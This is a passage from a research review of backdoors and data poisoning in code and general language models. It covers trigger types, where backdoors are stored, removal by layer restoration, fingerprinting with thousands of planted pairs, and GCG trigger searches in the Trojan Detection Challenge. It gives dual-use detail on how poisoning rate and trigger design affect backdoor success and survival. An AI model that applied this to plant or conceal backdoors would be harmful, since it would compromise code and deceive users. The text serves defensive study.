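Some evidence suggests that the code's appearance does matter. The shared adapter wrote the correct target for 38% of inputs with a renamed variable, about twice its false trigger rate, and also wrote each of the other targets for many of them. So it could distinguish these inputs from clean ones, even if it was poor at distinguishing the triggers from each other. Rewording the dead-code assertion had no effect on its success rate, and changing the condition lowered that rate by only about six points. A more direct test would use odd but harmless code of kinds never used as triggers.

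The constant-unfolding adapter looks particularly suspicious because it responded equally to everything. Its trigger works only in functions that contain a suitable number, about 17% of the dataset, and the researchers say the adapter therefore saw fewer poisoned examples. If so, at 1% poisoning, roughly 30 examples were enough for 10% success, while 140 or more examples of each other structural trigger gave at most 6%. Alternatively, some functions may have received the target even though the trigger didn't fit. The adapter would then have learned to write the target in ordinary code, which would explain both its success at 1% poisoning and its equal response to everything. The description of the poisoning procedure doesn't make clear which happened.

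The method-renaming adapter responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in this test, so its backdoor was too weak for its specificity to be measured. The researchers nevertheless interpret the adapter as specific, and suggest that a changed function name is so distinctive that the model doesn't confuse it with anything else. Elsewhere in the preprint, the success rate for the same trigger and poisoning level is 55.5%. The other four adapters' rates differ by no more than about six points between the two experiments, which suggests a mistake or a different adapter in this one case.

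The comment backdoors also responded to more than exact string matches. Adapters that had learned a single comment responded to a plain-English paraphrase of it between 14.5% and 22% of the time. For adapters with all three comments, the average response to paraphrases rose from 7.7% at 1% poisoning to 33.5% at 20%. The researchers interpret this rise as growing generalization, but the false trigger rate rose too. Subtracting it at each poisoning level leaves about 7, 17, 14 and 17 percentage points, so false triggers could account for nearly all the growth beyond 5% poisoning.

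In another test, the comment triggers' success rates fell to 5–10%, apparently because the researchers had inserted the comments into the prompt differently. The researchers treat these low rates as an artifact of that test, but the drop still suggests that these backdoors depend heavily on where the comment appears. A defender who tests suspicious comments would need to know this.

Lelle used a better design for measuring how broad a backdoor is, although with a general model that classified prompts. The trigger was a phrase citing a technical standard, and the tests used 42 phrases in ten categories, some unrelated to the trigger. These included random rare phrases for comparison, which the CodeGen test lacks. With 50 poisoned examples, new citations from the same series of standards activated the backdoor 96% of the time, similar citations of other standards 17%, and random rare phrases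 3%.

On a different base model, the same trigger gave a much broader backdoor, which activated on 90% of inputs when the added phrase began with the same common word as the trigger and 5% when it began with something else. Text triggers can therefore produce broad responses too, so the CodeGen study's division between precise comment triggers and imprecise structural ones may partly reflect its particular triggers and single base model.

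### Where the weights changed

Each CodeGen adapter has 80 parameter groups, four in each of the model's 20 layers. To see where the backdoors might be, the researchers subtracted a clean adapter's weight updates from a poisoned adapter's and ranked the groups by the size of the difference.

For the comment triggers, the largest changes were mostly in the attention part of the layers, which moves information between positions in the text. For the structural triggers, the 20 most changed groups were all in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers suggest that the model stores the two types of backdoor in different places.

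The researchers also switched off the feed-forward part of one layer at a time and counted how many layers mattered to each backdoor. A layer counted if switching it off lowered success by more than five points, or at least three outputs out of 40. The counts were 11, 13 and 11 for the comment triggers and 19, 9, 8, 14 and 10 for the structural triggers. The averages are close, at 11.7 and 12, and only variable renaming stands out, at 19, although the researchers describe the structural backdoors in general as more diffuse.

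This experiment also can't show that comment backdoors are stored in the attention part, because that part was never switched off. In fact, all three stopped working without the feed-forward part of the first layer, but that could be because the whole model stopped working.

Studies of general models suggest that text triggers aren't always stored in attention. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used text triggers and found the largest weight changes in the feed-forward parts and in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. Lelle copied internal values from a clean adapter into a poisoned one while it ran. Replacing one set of feed-forward values in four neighboring layers cut the backdoor's success from 73% to 3%, while replacing a set of attention values never brought it below 47%. Lelle didn't test the attention matrices that changed most in CodeGen, so these results may be compatible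 with the CodeGen results, but the type of trigger alone doesn't seem to determine where a backdoor is.

Lelle's experiment also shows that a ranking by weight change can be misleading, because the feed-forward matrices that had changed most were not the ones with the strongest effect on the backdoor.

### Removal by layer restoration

The CodeGen researchers tried to remove the backdoors by layer restoration. They set the adapter's contribution to zero in the parameter groups that had changed most, which restores the original CodeGen weights there. These are the results for the adapter with three comment triggers at 5% poisoning.

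| Trigger | No groups restored | 5 groups | 10 groups | 15 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 87.5% | 50.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Second comment | 93.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Third comment | 91.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ten restorations, the false trigger rate was 0% and the adapter predicted clean code as well as before. As with PLBART, testing only one backdoor would have been misleading, because after five restorations the first comment's success rate had fallen by almost half, but the second comment still worked nearly every time.

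In the structural adapter, the success rates of all five backdoors fell to 0% after five restorations. The researchers conclude that structural backdoors are more fragile, but that doesn't clearly follow, partly because the structural backdoors worked only 31% of the time to begin with, compared with 91% for the comment backdoors.

The groups also differ in size because CodeGen's feed-forward part expands each vector to four times its width, which makes its adapter matrices larger than those for the attention output. Five feed-forward groups at rank 16 contain 409,600 adapter weights, while ten attention-output groups contain 327,680. If the restored groups were of these types, as the rankings suggest, removing the structural backdoors meant resetting more of the adapter, even though it involved fewer groups.

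Another version of the experiment removed the adapter from whole layers, starting with the most changed. The three comment backdoors fell below 5% success after one, three and four layers, respectively. The structural backdoors all reached 0% after five. The researchers say the comment backdoors needed ten, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless eliminating the last few percent took six more layers. By this test, the comment backdoors look no harder to remove than the structural ones.

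Removing smaller pieces did not work. In two of the later layers, it took 25 or 26 of the 32 possible independent directions to account for 90% of the difference between poisoned and clean weights. Deleting up to the 16 largest directions from any one group had no measurable effect on the backdoors.

The biggest practical obstacle is that ranking the groups requires a clean adapter for comparison. The researchers had one because they had trained it on the same data without the poison. A defender who had a clean adapter could use it instead of the suspect one.

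A less exact reference might be enough to detect a backdoor, if not to remove it. Lelle compared adapters by how much the size of the weight changes varied from one matrix to another. On a small model, this measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones trained for the same task. On a larger model from the same family, it did only a little better than chance, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did.

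## How many pairs one model can hold: evidence from fingerprinting

PLBART and CodeT5 each held seven trigger-target pairs, and no CodeGen adapter had more than five triggers. Other researchers have put thousands of pairs into a single model, but for a benign purpose called fingerprinting. Before releasing a model, its owner secretly trains it to give chosen responses to chosen prompts, called keys. If a company later offers a suspiciously similar model online, the owner can send that model the keys and check for those responses.

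*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes fingerprinting as a protective use of backdoors. The key is the trigger and the response is the target, and the owner usually links the two by fine-tuning the model, as an attacker would. The number of fingerprints a model can hold is therefore some evidence of how many backdoors it can hold. The evidence is indirect because fingerprints are arbitrary pieces of text and nearly all the experiments use general language models.

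Owners can't reliably tell whether a suspect model was built from theirs by comparing the two models' weights, even when they have access to both. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far several models' weights were from those of Llama 2. One model built from Llama 2 was at a distance of 189, while three unrelated models were at 115 to 145. A secret pair of key and response, planted in the model, is more reliable. The paper found that one pair could be enough, but it mostly used ten keys, all with the same response, in case later training erased some of them.

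### Why an owner would want thousands

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, argue that ten or even a hundred pairs are too few. One reason is the risk of accusing the wrong company. Suppose the owner tests M keys and claims the model if at least m responses match, and an unrelated model has at most a 1/k chance of matching any one of them. Then

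false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

In an invented example, that chance is one in four, and the owner requires only half the responses to match because later training may have erased the rest. The formula's upper limit on the false positive rate is then about 29% with ten keys and about four in a million with 100.

Once an owner has used a key to prove a case, other companies can block it, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each key works only once.

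The most demanding case is an owner who gives every customer a differently fingerprinted copy. A few customers could collude by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the outputs differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each fingerprint into a random subset of the copies, so that any small group of customers will share some fingerprints. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they could almost always identify a culprit once each copy held about 500 fingerprints. For their theoretical guarantee, the total number of fingerprints must grow with 2^K × K^(K+1), where K is the number of colluders. Going from two colluders to three multiplies that total by about 20.

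### 24,576 pairs in Llama

Nasery and colleagues planted up to 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with eight billion weights. Each key was 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each response was a single token. Earlier fingerprinting methods had stopped at about a hundred pairs.

The number of pairs a model could hold depended mostly on the choice of keys and responses. Gibberish keys are easy to add in large numbers because they look nothing like ordinary prompts, so the model can memorise them without changing how it handles normal text. But a company hosting a stolen copy can filter out gibberish. Keys that look like natural sentences avoid the filter, although *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) points out that a key must also be something users won't type by accident.

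Natural keys cause a different problem if the response is a random word. The model has to learn absurd continuations of normal English sentences, and learning many of them damages its handling of similar sentences. With this design, general performance dropped markedly after 256 pairs. Nasery and colleagues therefore chose responses that were plausible but unlikely under the original model. In an invented example, the key is "The last train to the coast leaves at" and the response is "dawn". Training then only has to make a sensible continuation more likely.

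They also limited how far training could move the weights by pulling them partway back towards their original values at every step and by mixing in ordinary text that the original model had written. These are the results with 1,024 natural-looking keys. The score averages six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Response | Limits on weight change | Score | Pairs surviving later fine-tuning |
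|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but unlikely | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but unlikely | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The limits protected the model's general ability but made the pairs easier to erase. Nasery and colleagues chose their settings to maximize the model's score rather than the pairs' survival, so an owner who cared less about quality could probably keep more pairs.

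According to the abstract, 24,576 pairs did not degrade the model. That is slightly too strong, because the results section describes a small loss, and three other general models lost about 5% of their original scores after fingerprinting. None of the six tests involves programming, so the experiment doesn't show how thousands of pairs would affect the code a model writes.

### How many survive

Nasery and colleagues then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers. In the model with 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived, or more than 4,900. As the number of pairs rose, the share that survived fell, but the total that survived kept growing.

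A test straight after training would miss this interference. Before any further training, models with 1,024 and 4,096 pairs both recalled about 99% of them. But the more pairs a model held, the less probability it gave to each planted response, because the limits on weight change left less room for each pair. More pairs were therefore close to being forgotten. Those that disappeared tended to be the ones the model had learned least firmly, and nothing about how the original model processed a key or response predicted which pairs would be forgotten.

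Model size mattered less than one might expect. A Llama model with one billion weights also kept close to half of its 8,192 pairs, and with only 1,024 pairs, the smaller models kept a larger share than the model with eight billion weights.

Two other fingerprinting papers tested hundreds of pairs, and their results differ on the effect of adding more. Both edited the model's weights directly, using methods developed for correcting single facts. *From Construction to Injection* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) went from 10 pairs to 200 in general models, and detection was still 96.8% at 200. After pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller, detection was 90% with 10 pairs and 75.8% with 200. That fits the pattern in Llama, where a larger set of pairs was more fragile. The test was fairly lenient, though, because any of several responses to each key counted.

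*PREE* (2025) reports the opposite. Its LLaMA3-8B model recalled 93% of 250 pairs and 96% of 500. After further training on 52,000 examples, recall fell to 53% for the smaller set and 89% for the larger. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with 59% and 92%. The paper takes these results as proof that the method scales, but it is odd that the LLaMA model failed to recall nearly half of 250 pairs after further training and only about a tenth of 500, since there is no obvious reason why doubling the number of pairs should protect them. The larger set may have produced a stronger edit, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. In either case, the number of pairs was not the main influence on survival.

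### Three triggers and four behaviours

Fingerprinting tests how many pairs a model can store, but each pair affects only one prompt. Two smaller studies of general models used triggers that work across many inputs.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues' three triggers barely affected one another's success, but they all had the same target, so the model may not have needed to store three separate links. In another test that supports this explanation, they put 20 other words between the halves of a two-word trigger. The trigger's success rate fell from 86.8% to 43.7% when the model had learned only that trigger, but only from 88.2% to 86.4% when it had also learned other triggers with very similar internal representations. Training on several similar triggers seems to have taught the model one broad rule for all of them. If so, the model had less to learn than three separate pairs, and more than three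 inputs can activate the backdoor.

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of four triggers a different behaviour meant to be useful: refusing harmful requests, adopting a friendly style, identifying the model's maker and unlocking restricted medical answers. The triggers were tags in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model's operator writes and users normally don't see.

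Adapter-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that each held all four behaviours still responded almost perfectly to every tag. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the behaviours still worked reliably, but the access tag's success rate dropped substantially. Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviours compete for shared resources in the model and that stronger ones can suppress weaker ones.

One behaviour in one model is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper describes the access tag in Gemma as highly reliable on its own, but its success rate was 82%, the lowest of any tag in any of the models, so it was the most likely to suffer from any disturbance. The four tags also had nearly the same format and differed mainly in one word. One tag might therefore have triggered another's behaviour in Gemma, which would be cross-activation rather than competition for space. In the CodeGen adapters,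 too, the triggers that were weak alone seemed to be the ones that suffered when combined with others, at least partly because there were fewer samples.

The fingerprints in Llama and these four behaviours differed in what kind of later training weakened them most. Nasery and colleagues found that fingerprints survived training on mathematics problems better than training on Alpaca, perhaps because the mathematics resembled the keys less. In *Backdoor4Good*, the behaviours mostly survived training on general instructions, but some weakened after training on code. Li and colleagues suggest that survival depends on whether the later training changes how the model treats its system prompt. Somebody who turns a general model into a coding assistant therefore can't assume that the new training will either remove or preserve fingerprints or behaviours planted earlier.

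### Ten pairs in a code model

The largest number of distinct pairs reported in a code model appears to be ten. The larger counts all come from general models, including the thousand pairs in Pythia that the Trojan Detection Challenge used.

In *CLMTracing*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) planted those ten pairs in each of three code models, Phi-1, StarCoder2-7B and CodeLlama-7B. They call the method watermarking, but it works like the fingerprints above. The keys were strings of meaningless characters built according to a rule, and all ten had the same response, another meaningless string. Every key worked in every model. With the strongest version of the method, eight to ten keys still worked after further training on either of two sets of coding examples. Meaningless strings that did not follow the rule never produced the response.

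The paper also tests "watermarking capacity", meaning how many differently marked copies an owner could hand out, not how many pairs one copy can hold. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the response string and kept ten pairs in each copy. Longer strings allow more distinct responses, so more customers could each receive a copy with a response of their own. Five lowercase letters allow nearly 12 million responses.

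Zhang and colleagues argue that planted pairs harm code models more than text models, because code has to be syntactically correct as well as meaningful. When they planted the pairs by ordinary full fine-tuning, StarCoder2's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by a total of 23.7 points across four scores: the share of problems the model solved within one, five, ten and 25 attempts.

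Their other measurements suggest a different cause. Each training set included some ordinary coding examples alongside the keys, and fine-tuning StarCoder2 on those examples alone lowered its score by 19.8 points. So the keys can account for only a small part of the loss. StarCoder2 also solved more problems on the first attempt (32.7%, up from 27.7%) and did worse only when it had more attempts. If the training had damaged its syntax, its first attempts should have got worse too. More likely, its attempts became more alike, so additional ones helped less. The evidence from CodeLlama is more mixed, because the keys seemed to add to the damage on HumanEval but not on a second set of problems. Zhang and colleagues avoided any loss on HumanEval in StarCoder2 by changing only a small fraction of the weights.

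Pairs of meaningless strings are very different from a backdoor that alters code. *CodeMark* (2023) comes closer, with pairs that link two habits of programming style. It is designed to show whether someone has trained a model on a protected dataset. In one pair, when a program creates a list in a particular way, the model becomes more likely to write out a default value later that programmers usually omit. GPT-2 and CodeT5 models for code completion learned four such links, one or two at a time, and a statistical test detected all of them, with a probability of at most 0.21% that any result was due to chance.

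That experiment put no more than two links between patterns of ordinary code in one model. Such links also need far more training data than strings do. By Zhang and colleagues' count, CodeMark needs at least 206,089 training samples, while their own ten strings needed fewer than 100. They explain that a code pattern occurs in many different programs, and the model has to change its output in all of them. When they tried two of CodeMark's links with a much smaller training set, three of the six attempts failed.

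The contrast is sometimes smaller. The comment triggers in CodeGen worked in unfamiliar functions after at most 59 samples each, and Wang and colleagues needed even fewer for a single backdoor. Those triggers were rare additions to the code, whereas CodeMark uses constructs that programmers already use and is designed to produce a statistical tendency rather than a fixed output. The number of samples a link needs probably depends on how common its trigger is in normal code and how subtle the change is.

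### From fixed strings to code behaviours

Each fingerprint key is a complete prompt, and the owner tests the model with exactly the prompt it was trained on. A code trigger has to work inside functions the model has never seen, so the model must learn to recognise it in changing contexts. The Llama result therefore does not show that an attacker could plant 24,576 behaviours in a coding assistant.

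Nasery and colleagues found that recall fell from 99% to about 55% when they put extra instructions, such as a system prompt, around the keys. Training with a variety of system prompts repaired most of this loss, and a model with 4,096 pairs then recalled 98.6% of them. Thousands of pairs can therefore tolerate some change of context. But the keys and responses stayed intact in this test, whereas a renamed variable looks different in every function, and the model also has to find the right place for its target.

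The responses were also unusually easy to learn. The model had to produce only one token, to which it had given an average probability of 1.4% before training. Some targets in code might be nearly as easy, because insecure code often looks ordinary and a model may already tend to write it. Targets that depend on the surrounding program are harder. In PLBART and CodeT5, changing an operator in the right statement succeeded less often than inserting a fixed block, even with only seven pairs.

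A fingerprint also rarely interferes with normal use, since almost nobody else will send that exact sentence. But when triggers are made of ordinary code, the model has to distinguish each one from the others and from harmless code that resembles it. The CodeGen adapter with five structural triggers was already poor at both.

A shortage of storage is unlikely to explain that failure. CodeGen has about a third as many weights as the one-billion Llama, and the researchers trained only an adapter, but the Llama model kept about 4,000 pairs while CodeGen had trouble with five triggers. The first limit is probably the model's ability to tell similar pieces of code apart. To test this, researchers could add more and more code triggers, each with its own target and the same number of samples, and measure false triggers and cross-activation at every step.

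## The Trojan Detection Challenge: finding a thousand planted triggers

Unlike the owner of a fingerprinted model, who knows every key in it, a defender has to search for the triggers. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well people could find triggers when one model held a thousand trigger-target pairs.

The competition was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers planted the pairs in two sizes of Pythia, a family of general language models. The base track used a model with 1.4 billion weights, and the large track used one with 6.9 billion. Pythia isn't a code model, but some of the targets were system commands that could damage a computer if a program ran them automatically.

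Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team came first in the base track and second in the large one, describe the task in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Each model had 100 targets, and ten different triggers led to each target. Many of the triggers were harmless-looking sentences. Every team received the backdoored model, the original Pythia model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. Teams had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets and could submit 20 guesses per target.

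The base track allowed two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, and the large track allowed four. After a three-month development period, the organisers released new models with new triggers and targets for a five-day test. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 registered participants in the base track and 121 in the large track, though far fewer appeared in the final rankings.

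### Recall and reverse-engineered attack success rate

The organisers scored whether a team had found the planted triggers and whether its guesses made the model produce the targets. They measured both with BLEU, which counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share and is 1 when the texts are identical.

The first score is called recall. For a target i, let Y be the set of planted triggers and X the set of guesses. For each planted trigger y, the scorer looks for the guess x that resembles it most, then averages the results:

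recall for target i = (1/|Y|) × Σ over y in Y of [the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X].

The overall recall is the average over all targets. Extra guesses can't lower it, because only the best match for each planted trigger counts.

The second score is the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR. The scorer gives each guess to the model and compares the model's output G with the target T:

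REASR = average of BLEU(G, T) over all guesses.

The final score was the average of recall and REASR.

In an invented example, a model has one target, APPLE, and two planted triggers, "The ferry was late again on Tuesday" and "My aunt keeps bees behind her garage".

| Submission | Recall | REASR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jumbles of unrelated words, both of which make the model write APPLE | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
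| "The train was late again on Friday", which has no effect on the model | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Both planted triggers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The jumbled words force the target every time but reveal nothing about what the attacker planted. The sentence about the train shares five of seven words, and several runs of consecutive words, with the trigger about the ferry, though it isn't a trigger itself. Its BLEU score is 0.43 against that trigger and 0 against the sentence about the bees, for an average of 0.22.

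A recall of 0.17 therefore doesn't mean that a team found 17% of the triggers. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis that revisits the competition's results, Maloyan (2026) warns against reading the score as ordinary detection recall.

### Searching with gradients

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token triggers, so nobody can try them all. For image models, a search can adjust each pixel slightly and keep the changes that make the target output more likely. A search over text can't do this, because no token lies halfway between "ferry" and "train".

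Most of the successful teams used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers had published a few months earlier as a way to break the safety training of chatbots. GCG starts with some string and measures the probability the model assigns to the target following that string. It then uses a gradient to estimate how replacing each token would change that probability. The estimate is rough, so GCG tries some of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

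GCG optimises only the probability of the target, so it does not favour the string the attacker used in training over any other string with the same effect.

Through tuning, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17, partly by concentrating on whichever token of the target the model was least likely to produce. A full submission needed 1,600 guesses, which would have taken under eight hours at the new speed, compared with about 53 hours at the old one, slightly over the base track's limit.

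### Nearly every target, almost no triggers

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared several search methods on the smaller model. The organisers supplied PEZ, GBDA and UAT as baselines. ARCA is another published search method.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
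| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team forced the model to produce nearly every target. The team reported that it had forced all of them and lost a few points only because the organisers' computer rounded numbers slightly differently. Most other participants also got close to 100%, some with simple trial-and-error searches that didn't use gradients. The published version of GCG reached only 7%, so a defender who runs it once without tuning and finds nothing has learned very little about the model.

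Straznickas and colleagues write, however, that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers, and that nobody's recall exceeded 17%. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have done about as well, because they share some words with the planted ones by chance. Maloyan and colleagues put their recall at 14% to 17%, and Straznickas and colleagues put it at about 14% to 16%.

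Maloyan's thesis uses only the bottom of that range, 0.14, and so gives the best method a lead of 0.027. This probably overstates the lead, which disappears at the top of the range. All the other methods in the table scored below 0.14, worse than random sentences, presumably because their guesses looked less like sentences.

The thesis also suggests that the gap between forcing targets and recovering triggers grows with model size, but its experiments used only the 1.4-billion-weight model. The competition's results on a larger model add little support. Straznickas and colleagues' REASR was 97% and 98% in the two tracks, and their recall was at chance level in both, so the gap had almost no room to grow.

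One entry's progress, which came almost entirely from forcing targets, shows which of the two scores teams were improving. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes an entry that came ninth of 26 in the base track and seventh of 16 in the large one. A first attempt without gradients scored under 2 out of 100. GCG raised that to about 20, and a series of changes took it to 56. By then the entry forced almost every target, but its recall was only about 13. The overall score is the average of the two, so nearly 100 for forcing targets and 13 for recall gives about 56.

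The known triggers made the model extremely confident about their targets, so Suri then tried to raise recall by collecting more working strings than needed and submitting the ones that made the model most confident. Recall rose from about 13 to 16, still no better than random sentences.

### Unintended triggers

The strings the teams found are called unintended triggers because they make the model produce a planted target although nobody trained it to respond to them. Similarly, the CodeGen adapters wrote insecure lines in response to structural changes that were absent from their training data. The Pythia strings, though, came from a deliberate search, and an ordinary user would be very unlikely to type one.

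A search that comes close to a planted trigger may not be drawn to it, because similar strings often work better. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the known triggers to see whether it could find similar strings that made the target even more likely. It did so for about two thirds of the triggers in the base track's final model and 94.5% of those in the earlier development model.

Fifty steps of search reduced the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. If a planted trigger made its target 50% likely, a 30% reduction would raise that to about 62%, and a 70% reduction to about 81%. A search that begins at the right answer therefore usually moves away from it. Suri's ranking didn't help much for the same reason, since many strings besides the planted triggers also made the model very confident.

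Straznickas and colleagues tried several other measures of a good trigger, hoping that one would favour the planted ones, and none did.

The difference between the two models was deliberate. Mazeika (2023), one of the organisers, told participants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the final models had "fewer negative examples" and that teams might therefore get a lower REASR. The term "negative examples" is unclear, but it probably refers to unintended triggers, because removing those would make the targets harder to force. Straznickas and colleagues describe the change as extra adversarial training, meaning training against the kind of search the teams were using. The change did make the targets harder to force from a random start, but the best teams still forced nearly all of them.

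Planting many backdoors in one model may create unintended triggers. *Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors in pre-trained language models, also found unintended triggers when searching models trained with several triggers. It suggests that the combined internal representation of several triggers can resemble that of an unrelated string, which then also works as a trigger. This is plausible, but testing it would require counting unintended triggers in models that differ only in the number of planted pairs.

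### Why a working trigger doesn't prove a backdoor

Suppose a defender suspects that a model has a backdoor that produces a certain command, and a search finds a string that makes the model write exactly that command. That does not prove that somebody planted the string as a trigger.

But the same kind of search also works on models without backdoors. In a separate track of the competition, teams had to make Llama 2, a safety-trained chat model with no planted backdoors, produce harmful text. Straznickas and colleagues point out that both tasks require an input that leads to a chosen output, and they used GCG for both. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, note that most strings found this way are accidents of ordinary training.

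How much a working trigger tells the defender depends on how often the search would succeed on a clean model. Imagine that one model in ten has a backdoor, and that the search forces the suspicious output in 98% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones. The probability that a model is backdoored, given that the search succeeded, is

(0.1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 10.8%.

If the search succeeded in only 1% of clean models, a successful search would raise the probability that a model has a backdoor from 10% to about 92%.

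These numbers are invented, but they show why a defender needs a clean model for comparison. A string that forces the output in the suspect model but has no effect on the original is better evidence of a planted trigger than one that works on both. It still isn't conclusive, because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model responds to odd strings. Detection is also harder with code models because a clean one may write insecure code without any unusual string in the prompt.

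Even if the defender has other proof that the model is backdoored, an unintended trigger doesn't reveal how the attacker activates the backdoor. This matters in practice, according to Suri, because a developer who knew the exact triggers could search the training data for them, find where the poisoned samples came from and exclude that source in future. An unintended trigger is a jumble of words that happens to work, so it won't appear in the data.

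### What many pairs offer a defender

A defender has more information about a model with a thousand pairs than about a model with one, at least if some of the pairs are already known. The teams could learn what a typical trigger looked like from 200 known triggers, but they apparently couldn't use a trigger for one target to infer the wording of a trigger for another. The random-sentence baseline already uses the general style of the known triggers, and nobody clearly beat it.

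The known triggers were much more useful as starting points for a search. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for one target's trigger by starting from a known trigger for a completely different target, they often needed far fewer steps than when they started from random tokens or ordinary text, sometimes only one to three. Suri found the same thing, and starting from known triggers raised Suri's score from about 20 to 30. Suri then added each newly found trigger to the pool of starting points, which accounts for much of the later rise to 56.

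Suri had the idea after noticing that the search for one target's trigger often produced intermediate strings that made the model write other planted targets.

The backdoors in the model therefore seem to be connected. Straznickas and colleagues speculate that training created a path between the triggers inside the model, and Suri suspects that it pushed them close together. Neither tested the idea. The model may instead have learned a general distinction between inputs that call for a planted output and inputs that don't. It would then already recognize a known trigger as calling for a planted output, and the search would only have to change which target appears. This would resemble the structural triggers in CodeGen, where the adapter could tell altered code from clean code but often wrote the wrong target.

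The teams used this connection only to find working strings faster, though it could also help someone who has found one backdoor learn whether there are more. It didn't lead anyone to the planted triggers, so a defender can't use it to tell when they have found every backdoor.

A competition with one backdoor per model had a different result. Its organisers planted a trigger in each of five Llama 2 models that would make the model answer harmful requests, and scored submissions by how harmful the answers became. *Competition Report* (2024) shows that, for one of these models, the planted trigger scored better than every submission. The best submission for that model contained four consecutive characters of the seven-character trigger, so the search does seem to have moved towards the planted string.

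Those triggers may have been easier to recover because they had to work with any harmful request, rather than because of the number of backdoors. A Pythia trigger only had to produce one fixed text by itself. A string that works by accident with one input is less likely to work with hundreds, so testing candidates on many inputs should eliminate many unintended triggers. Code triggers usually have to work in many different functions, which might make them easier to recover than the sentences in Pythia.

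### What the competitors knew

Straznickas and colleagues list three advantages that the teams had over a real defender: they knew every target exactly, they knew some of the triggers, and they had the original model. Knowing the targets matters most, because a gradient search looks for triggers that make a chosen output more likely. Someone who downloads a model and wonders whether it has a backdoor doesn't know which output to choose. They could try to recover the targets first, which is called target inversion.

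Disclosing the targets also removes much of the reason to look for triggers. Every target was a fixed text, so a company that knew all 100 could block them with a simple filter on the model's output, without finding any triggers. The filter would be less effective against targets that vary with the input, such as a changed operator in a line of code.

Teams with the targets, 200 example triggers and the original model did no better than chance at recovering the triggers, so a defender with none of these shouldn't expect the same methods to do better. Straznickas and colleagues add that a sufficiently careful attacker might make recovery impossible in principle, although Maloyan and colleagues note that published demonstrations of this cover only toy models.

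Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting a backdoor to be much easier than reconstructing its trigger, but the competition didn't test this, because every team knew from the start that its model had backdoors. A review of later work, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests, they ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, without being given the trigger. The review cautions that this may not carry over to other model families or to attackers who prepare for such a classifier.

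### Attempts to recover the planted trigger since 2023

In December 2023, Mazeika announced the release of the hidden triggers and the final models so that researchers could compare new methods with the leaderboard. Since then, no published method appears to have clearly improved on a recall of 0.17. Maloyan's 2026 thesis still gives the competition's figure as the best result.

Bhasin and colleagues have made some progress on other models with a method that adds a verification step to separate planted triggers from accidental ones. This step makes small changes to a candidate trigger, such as different capitalisation or an added punctuation mark, and checks whether the model still gives the same response. They reason that training makes a model tolerate small variations in a planted trigger, while an accidental one depends on its exact characters. They tested the whole method on 12 Llama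 2 models, half of them clean, and the verification step on the five competition models that had one backdoor each.

The method also uses a larger change, adding a short instruction after the candidate, but the paper contradicts itself about what the result means. In one place, it says that planted triggers still work after this change and accidental ones don't. In another, it treats a large change in the output as a sign of a planted trigger. Anyone using this part of the method would first have to find out which version is right.

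Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, report that they reliably recovered the actual trigger phrases, not just strings with the same effect. Their search builds a phrase one token at a time and avoids words that the model already associates with the target label. They worked with classifiers, where the defender can try each label in turn. That is a much smaller problem than searching for an unknown target sentence or piece of code.

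A scanner from Microsoft needs neither the trigger nor the target in advance. Models often memorise their poisoned training samples, so the scanner has the model generate a large amount of text, looks for strings that keep recurring and checks whether any of them affects the model the way a trigger would. According to the same 2026 review, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for insecure code.

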